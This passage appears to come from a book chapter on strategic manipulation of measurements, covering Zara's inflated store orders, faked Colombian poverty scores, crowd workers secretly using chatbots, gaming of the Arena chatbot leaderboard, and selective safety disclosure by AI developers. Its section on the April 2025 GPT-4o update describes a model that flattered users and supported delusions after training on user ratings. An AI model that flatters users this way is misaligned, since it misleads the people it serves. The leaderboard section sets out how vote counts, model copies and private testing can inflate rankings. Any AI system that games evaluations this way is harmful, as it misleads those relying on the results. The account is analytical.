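*Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network* (Caro and Gallien, 2007) describes how Zara used to distribute clothes to its stores. Each week, store managers received a list of available items that did not state how many of each the warehouse held. They requested a quantity in each size, and a warehouse team cut the requests to fit the stock. Zara rewarded managers mainly for their own store's sales. MIT News reported that orders had no upper limit, and that unsold clothes piled up in some stores while others ran out.

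Suppose the warehouse has 60 coats, two stores need 40 each, and the team cuts all requests in the same proportion. If both managers honestly ask for 40, each store gets 30. If one asks for 80 instead, that store gets 40 and the other gets 20. If both ask for 80, each store gets 30 again, but the records show demand for 160 coats instead of the true 80. According to Huang and colleagues, Zara's demand forecasts drew on these requests.

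The evidence that managers inflated their requests is weaker than later papers suggest. Caro and Gallien, who worked with the company, write that they "believe" managers often asked for more than they needed, and infer this from the managers' pay and the scarcity of popular items. Sales records could hardly settle the question, because if a manager asks for 30 coats, receives 12 and sells 12, nobody learns whether the store could have sold 30.

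Zara addressed this by relying less on managers' requests. The new process forecasts demand from past sales as well as the managers' input, and a mathematical model chooses the shipments. Sales are harder to inflate than requests because a manager can raise them only by selling more. Caro and colleagues (2010) estimate from a controlled field experiment, reported in *Zara Uses Operations Research to Reengineer Its Global Distribution Process*, that the new process raised sales by 3% to 4%, or about \$233 million in 2007 and \$353 million in 2008. The increase doesn't measure what inflated requests had cost the company, because the model also improved the way Zara matched sizes to stores.

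### Poverty scores in Colombia

Starting in the 1990s, Colombia used a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100 to decide who could get subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. Families in towns generally qualified with a score of 47 or less. Municipal officials organised door-to-door interviews and entered the answers into a program that calculated the score. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

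The central government gave municipal officials the formula some time after July 1997. From 1998, the number of people dropped sharply just above a score of 47, and the drop grew over the following years. Camacho and Conover checked whether a change in the population or in who was interviewed could explain the drop. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which did not affect anyone's benefits, showed a smooth distribution of scores. The split of interviews between poorer and richer neighbourhoods also stayed about the same, so officials had not simply become better at finding poor families.

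They then recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched, so the manipulation was mainly in the answers, not the final scores. Next they looked for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were nearly identical, and found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar records. Of these, 97% scored below the cutoff, compared with half the people in the 1993 survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They all had a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same official had entered the data.

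Families may also have lied. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people who hid belongings or borrowed children for the interview. But thousands of families in different neighbourhoods could not have produced identical answers on their own. Local politicians had a motive, because voters wanted the benefits. The drop at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been closer, although this is only a correlation. Before officials had the formula, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose before elections. In the published version, Camacho and Conover (2011) call the timing of the interviews strategic and the later manipulation of scores corrupt.

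The case departs from the standard model of strategic classification because a third party filled in the features and could make a family look poorer by entering different answers. Jury's remedy of a stricter cutoff would have achieved little, since an official can enter answers worth 31 points as easily as answers worth 46. A bunching test would have missed the 45,000 identical records, because they lie 16 points below the cutoff and do not add to the cluster of scores next to it. Only the comparison of answers exposed them.

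### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model flattered users and supported delusions and destructive ideas. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

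OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains what had changed in training. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for example whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

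A moderate change in the weights can have a large effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and the ratings score it 2 points above. With weights of 80% on the main signal and 20% on the ratings, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind. With weights of 60% and 40%, it is 0.2 points ahead. If the base model gives both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 5 in the formula for the ideal policy, the share of flattering answers rises from 12% to 73%.

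OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour before release generally gave good results, but none of its release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use, which is much the same evidence that the new reward relied on. A model that pleases people too much will do well on all of these measures. Further retraining on the ratings would not have exposed the fault either, since a performatively stable model can be as sycophantic as any other.

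OpenAI knows first-hand what it changed, how the tests came out and when it withdrew the update, but it inferred the cause. In its first statement, quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account three days later, it blamed several changes, called this an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The account includes no comparison with a model trained without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

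The simplest explanation is that users honestly approved of answers that pleased them. OpenAI then used their approval as evidence that the answers were good for users. OpenAI's account gives no sign that people rated answers strategically, and a single user has little reason to, because one rating among millions hardly affects the next model.

Williams and colleagues had already shown that training on ratings from simulated users can produce harmful flattery. The update suggests that real users' ratings sometimes encourage flattery too, though it doesn't show how often. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

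After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised that concerns about a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, could block a release even when user trials looked good. It planned to give expert testers more say and, in some cases, to have volunteers try a model before release. The tests and experts could provide evidence that does not depend on whether users were pleased, but the volunteers might well like the same answers as other users.

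### Paid workers who hand the task to a model

Labelers paid by the item have a more obvious reason to be careless. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports that noise in preference labels often exceeds 20% in real datasets. Some of this noise may be honest disagreement, so the figure does not measure carelessness. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) reports that it is unclear how label quality relates to the trained model's performance, which makes it hard for a developer to judge how much care is worth paying for.

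Chatbots gave workers a new way to save effort. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model when asked to summarise a text. Chatbots summarise well, so the rate may not have applied to other tasks.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured the use of models by paid survey respondents in July and August 2025, with a survey about privacy and drones. They recruited 250 people in the United States from Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a rival site aimed at academic researchers, and recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. They suspected people of using a model if they both copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open-ended question, or admitted using one.

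| Site and version of the survey | Participants | Suspected use of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, copying and pasting disabled | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The choice of site mattered far more than any other factor. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants in the basic version also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. The request not to use AI may have helped on Prolific, but the drop from four people to none could easily be due to chance.

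Disabling copy and paste did not produce good data. In this version, Xu and Malkin had to estimate the use of models from other signs in the answers and records. They found that 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. They also found that 13.7% left no record of their typing, which suggests that these participants had switched off the code that blocked pasting.

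Asking people directly whether they had used a model worked no better on Prolific. Everyone there said no, including those who had pasted in their answers, although the survey promised that the reply would not affect their pay. Some people on Mechanical Turk said yes, but some of them may have clicked at random.

Xu and Malkin also compared the 46 suspected users with the other 153. Of the suspected users, 67.4% answered a simple comprehension question correctly, against 90.9% of the others, and 16 wanted to have dinner with a scientist, against one of the others. But 41 of the 46 came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 from Prolific, so these differences may be partly due to the site.

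The suspected users were not faster either. They took a median of about ten minutes on the survey, compared with six for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. They may have been saving effort rather than time, or doing several jobs at once. Researchers nevertheless often treat speed as a warning sign. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, and 100 of them had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign.

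Most of the 44 had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions, usually a warning or an attention check. Velutharambath and colleagues note that a warning may give workers the idea, and that researchers have no reliable way to detect the text afterwards. Some researchers left suspected answers in their data without marking them. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) notes that some participants may only want to translate instructions or improve their wording, so not every such use is a shortcut.

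These studies concern written answers, but a labeler who compares two chatbot answers only has to click on one. The labeler could paste both into a chatbot and click on the one it recommends, without pasting anything back. The developer would then be paying for the chatbot's preference instead of the labeler's. The usual checks might not reveal this, because a good chatbot can answer many test items correctly, and labelers who consult the same chatbot will agree with one another, which peer prediction would reward. A developer could still record what labelers copy, or have them work on a computer without access to other models.

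### Judging users by a known gap between models

Developers can't supervise ordinary users in these ways. *Users as Annotators* instead estimates users' attentiveness from how often they prefer the stronger of two models (see the section on scores and payments). The method starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users, estimates each user's level from their choices, revises the guess to fit those estimates, and repeats.

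A developer can't tell how attentive users are from their choices alone. A user who picks the stronger model's answer 60% of the time could be fully attentive, if that model's answers are better 60% of the time, or only 20% attentive, if they are always better. The developer therefore needs a separate estimate of how often the stronger model's answers are better, which the paper suggests getting from experts who label a few dozen comparisons. An error in this estimate changes every user's attentiveness score but not the users' ranking, so the developer can still discard the least attentive fifth.

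A more serious problem arises if the gap differs between users. Somebody who asks only easy questions, which both models answer equally well, will look like somebody who clicks at random. The paper suggests grouping users by the kind of question they ask.

The gap in quality between the two models also matters. Suppose each user makes 50 comparisons, and a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model 74% of the time. A user with an attentiveness of 0.98 will choose it about 37 times, and a careless one, with an attentiveness of 0.2, about 27 times. Chance typically moves these counts by three or four, so the method can usually tell the two users apart. If a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model only 60% of the time, the expected counts are 30 and 26, and many careless users will pass. But a wide gap means giving users worse answers, and the paper cites evidence that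 comparisons with very poor answers can make training less effective.

The paper tested the method on 400 simulated users, whose attentive choices were made by a reward model. Removing the least attentive fifth raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both answers came from the same model, removing users made no difference. The simulated users were careless in exactly the way the method assumes, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on real users.

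Even a perfect measure of attention would not have prevented the problem with GPT-4o, because people can read every answer closely and still like the flattering ones. Such people would have passed the check as long as they usually preferred the stronger model, and their ratings would have counted in full.

None of these cases shows labelers steering a large model towards their own political or moral views, although Kleine Buening and colleagues' theory is about labelers who care about the finished model's outputs. Such labelers would be hard to find in a developer's records, because a preference between two answers has no cutoff around which false reports would cluster.

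## Leaderboards and developers' reports on their own models

Developers want their chatbots to place high in public rankings because customers, investors and other companies treat this as a sign of quality. This motive is obvious, whereas a labeler's wish to steer a chatbot may not be detectable in the data. Developers supply the models for these rankings and sometimes decide which results the public sees. They also write many of the reports on how safe their models are and how fast those models are improving.

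### From votes to ranks

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is the best-known leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes between two anonymous answers. Its operator ranks the models by scores it gets from fitting the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to turn labelers' choices into a reward. A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of the votes between them. The scores account for opponents' strength, so a model that wins half its votes against strong rivals ranks above one that wins half against weak rivals.

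The leading models are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model had a win rate of only 58% against the model in 20th place. That is a lead of about 56 points, an average of about 3 points per place. Chance can easily produce a 3-point difference. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched rivals, the standard error of a model's score is about 11 points, and after 10,000 votes it is still about 3.5.

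### The best of 27

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited Arena using records of two million votes and 243 models. They found that the operator let some developers privately test many versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 10 private models from Google, none from academic laboratories, and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4.

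Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and each one's measured score is its true score plus a normally distributed error with standard error $s$. The highest of the 27 scores is then too high by an average of

$$s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 27\,z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{26}\,dz\;\approx\;2.0\,s.$$

Here $\varphi(z)$ is the normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a given version's error is below $z$ standard errors, so $\Phi(z)^{26}$ is the chance that the other 26 versions all fall below the best one. With 1,000 votes for each version, the developer gains about 22 points, enough to move up seven places near the top. Testing another 27 versions would add only 3 points, while ten times as many votes for each version would cut the gain to 7 points. The developer gains this advantage even if every vote is honest and every published score is genuine.

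Singh and colleagues checked this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if these were the usual 95% intervals. Two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual.

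They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Part of that gap may be a real difference in quality, and a developer that releases its better version has not misled anyone. Only the part due to luck is misleading, and an operator could remove it by discarding the private votes and scoring the released version on new ones. How much developers gain in practice is therefore uncertain, and the simulations don't settle it, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

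Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The operator showed some developers' models far more often than others'. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of a day's votes, compared with at most 3.3% for one from the startup Reka. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely tracks Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

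The researchers also had a stake in the outcome, because several worked for Cohere, a developer that had entered models on Arena. They began the study after one of those models seemed to appear too rarely. The operator has published a response, and *Leaderboard Hacking* describes the extent of the problems as debated.

Singh and colleagues want the operator to publish every score permanently, including those from private tests, and to limit private versions to, for example, three at a time. With three equally good versions, the expected gain from luck falls from 2.0 standard errors to about 0.85. Publishing every score would let readers see how many attempts the developer made and allow for luck.

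### Extra copies

A developer can benefit from luck even if every model it submits appears on the leaderboard. Suppose two developers have equally good models. With one entry each, both have a 1/2 chance of ranking first. If one developer enters a second copy of its model, it has two of the three equal entries, so its chance rises to 2/3. With nine entries, its chance would be 9/10.

Hays and colleagues prove that developers can gain in this way under Arena's current method if their models have a realistic chance of coming first but aren't certain to. Their proof assumes that voters are honest and follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the problem comes only from the limited number of votes.

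Under a proposed rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, each developer ranks its own models before seeing the results. If the votes contradict that ranking, the operator gives all the models involved the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer ranks copy A above copy B. If A scores 1069 and B scores 1052, nothing changes. If the scores are reversed, both copies receive 1052. The developer's best score is A's score in either case, so the second copy provides no extra chance of winning. In the example with two developers, the chance of first place returns to 1/2.

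The Isotonic Mechanism, described in the section on scores and payments, would instead average the two scores when they contradict the ranking. Both copies would then get 1060.5, and the developer would keep half of its expected gain from the extra copy.

Developers can still gain something under the new rule, because a new entry changes which opponents the other models face. Hays and colleagues prove that a developer who does anything other than submit each distinct model once can gain at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is now the number of votes for each pair of models. Quadrupling the votes therefore halves the bound. They don't give the constant in the main theorem, so the guarantee can't be used to calculate how much a developer could gain with the tens or hundreds of votes per pair that Arena typically collects. In simulations based on Arena's data, the rule made copies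 nearly worthless and improved the ranking, even when developers ranked their own models imperfectly.

### Votes, prompts and irrelevant models

*Leaderboard Hacking* drops the assumption that everyone votes honestly. It uses more than 100,000 stored votes on 55 models to measure how far someone could raise a chosen model on the leaderboard by adding more votes.

| What the manipulator adds | Limit | Largest rise |
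|---|---|---|
| False votes | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Honest votes on prompts that suit the model | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Copies of some other model | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Copies, then prompts | both limits | 45 places |

False votes on other models, and copies of those models, can raise the favoured model for the same reasons as in standard RLHF, which also ranks by Borda count (see the section on learning rules). False votes amounting to less than 2% of the total were often enough to raise it two or three places.

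The number of votes a manipulator needs grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard. Arena's main text ranking has over five million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000. The researchers didn't try to manipulate the live site, which tries to block automated voting. Their results apply most directly to smaller rankings, such as those for coding or search.

The theorem of Hays and colleagues limits how much a new entry can change other models' chances, but it assumes that all voters share the same tastes. Real voters' tastes differ, so the effect of copies here does not contradict the theorem. You-Rank-We-Rank removes the lucky gains from having several entries, but the extra copies remain as opponents and can still shift other models' scores.

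*Leaderboard Hacking* proposes a different remedy for copies, which gives more weight to wins by models that do well overall. This remedy reduced the largest rise from 15 places to 8 but increased the average rise from 2.74 to 2.81. An operator can limit the effect of chosen prompts by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. Verified accounts make it easier to spot someone whose votes always help one model, though not a large group whose members each cast a few false votes.

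A developer can also train its model for the test. According to *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), *Leaderboard Incentives*, by Chen, Zhang and Hardt, examines how a benchmark's design encourages such training and whether the resulting ranking still reflects the models' underlying quality. Chen, Zhang and Hardt analyse a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the organiser gives every model the same training for the test before scoring it. This reduces the advantage of developers that have already trained their models for the test. The ranking then measures how well models do after this training rather than as released.

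### When silence counts as bad news

A developer that reports on its own safety or progress chooses both what to measure and what to publish, whereas on a leaderboard other people cast the votes. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a reason to expect that such a party would reveal everything anyway.

Suppose every developer has a safety score, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and can either publish its true score, with proof, or say nothing. If readers assume that silent developers have the average score of 50, every developer above 50 publishes. The silent ones now average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and the process continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process *unravelling*, and it means readers can assume that a silent developer has the lowest possible score.

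Unravelling stops early if readers don't know whether a developer has any evidence. Let a share $p$ of developers have a score and the rest have run no test. Developers with scores below some level $t$ hide among those who have nothing to publish, and $t$ must equal the average quality of everyone who is silent:

$$t=\frac{50(1-p)+p\cdot\frac{t}{100}\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-p)+p\cdot\frac{t}{100}}.$$

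Readers credit a silent developer with a score of $t$, which is 41 if half the developers have a score. Even if 90% have one, $t$ is 24, so a developer with a score of 5 can stay silent and receive credit for 24. Private testing on Arena had a similar effect because readers didn't know how many versions a developer had tried. If they had known that a score was the best of 27, they could have subtracted two standard errors to correct for it.

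Publishing a score can also harm a developer for reasons unrelated to the score, for instance by helping competitors. If publishing harms a developer as much as losing 10 points would, every developer with a score below 20 stays silent, and readers assume that those developers scored 10 on average. The argument fails completely if readers can't check what a developer publishes. A developer with a score of 5 can then announce 95, so a favourable announcement is no more informative than silence.

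### METR and Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has seen evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public. The evidence concerns how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The company must observe or expect this rate, and AI must be a plausible cause. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in this project.)

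Anthropic stated in an August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

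METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the uncertainty most relevant to whether they had. A single estimate just below a cutoff can't show manipulation the way millions of poverty scores can. The difference between the two versions is stronger evidence that the public one understated the acceleration.

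METR then made its own estimate from internal data and interviews gathered between August and October, and published it on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. On a composite of many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, and other reasonable assumptions gave between 1.1 and 2.9. METR attributed most of the increase, perhaps 80%, to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

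Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it did this to keep out confidential details that might help competitors speed up. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa recounts that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

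This arrangement solves the first problem with unravelling, because readers know that the evidence exists. They still can't check it, and they can't treat the redactions as bad news, as Grossman and Milgrom's argument requires, because the stated reason is that publication would have a downside, which would apply whether the evidence pointed to fast progress or slow. It is also unclear which conclusion Anthropic would prefer, so readers can't tell which way to correct for its stake. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and evidence of rapid progress might attract investors but also alarm regulators.

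Cotra reports that in the week METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings to mean that the company had already crossed it. But METR's estimate is for October, so it doesn't show that the August figure was wrong.

### Choosing which number to publish

A developer with several honest measurements can mislead readers by choosing which ones to publish. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A company could publish the 12 to look fast or "less than 2" to look cautious.

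These figures may not contradict each other, because they measure different things. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would require research methods to improve two to three times as fast, since part of progress comes from computing power used in training. Suppose progress in methods depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, so that it grows with the square root of each. If computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, researchers must do four to nine times as much work ($2^2$ to $3^2$). Because easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times, close to what staff reported. All of this depends on the assumed formula. Kwa (2026), also of METR, infers from the code figures only that researchers have become more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good as the old. Kwa notes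 that others at METR disagree.

Outside reviewers can also find plain errors. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report from February, it found the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. The survey was also small, and its answer options were coarse. METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's claim of very low risk. It still agreed with the claim because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

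### How much developers should disclose

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets such as its use of computing power. It prefers to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions with as much evidence as they can share. If the withheld details would help other developers speed up, publishing them could add to the danger that METR was trying to measure. But the same details are commercially valuable, so readers can't tell from the redactions whether safety or commercial secrecy mattered more.

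Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that confidential review works best when experts already agree on what to check. An accountant can examine private books because accounting has settled standards. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and they can't develop one if they have to accept other people's private judgement. METR's benchmark estimate shows the value of open evidence, because outsiders can question its assumptions, which they can't do with the redacted evidence METR relied on more heavily.

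One compromise is to show the evidence to people who can demand it but need not publish it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions if the assessment could not have been published without them, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. Officials could then check METR's reasoning without revealing the details to competitors, although they would need experts to interpret the evidence.

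The strength of a favourable review as evidence depends on the reviewers' terms of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a right of veto creates the same problem as private testing on Arena, because readers see only the reviews that the developer allowed and don't know whether it blocked others. The later assessment was more open, since METR could at least disclose redactions.

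According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for that assessment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work. This removes one pressure on the auditors in Gujarat, whose clients paid them. Anthropic still chose its evaluator and could decline individual requests for data, and METR needs the company's consent to continue. The closest equivalent to the Gujarat reforms would be for a public body to choose the evaluators and have a second team examine a sample of the same unredacted evidence.
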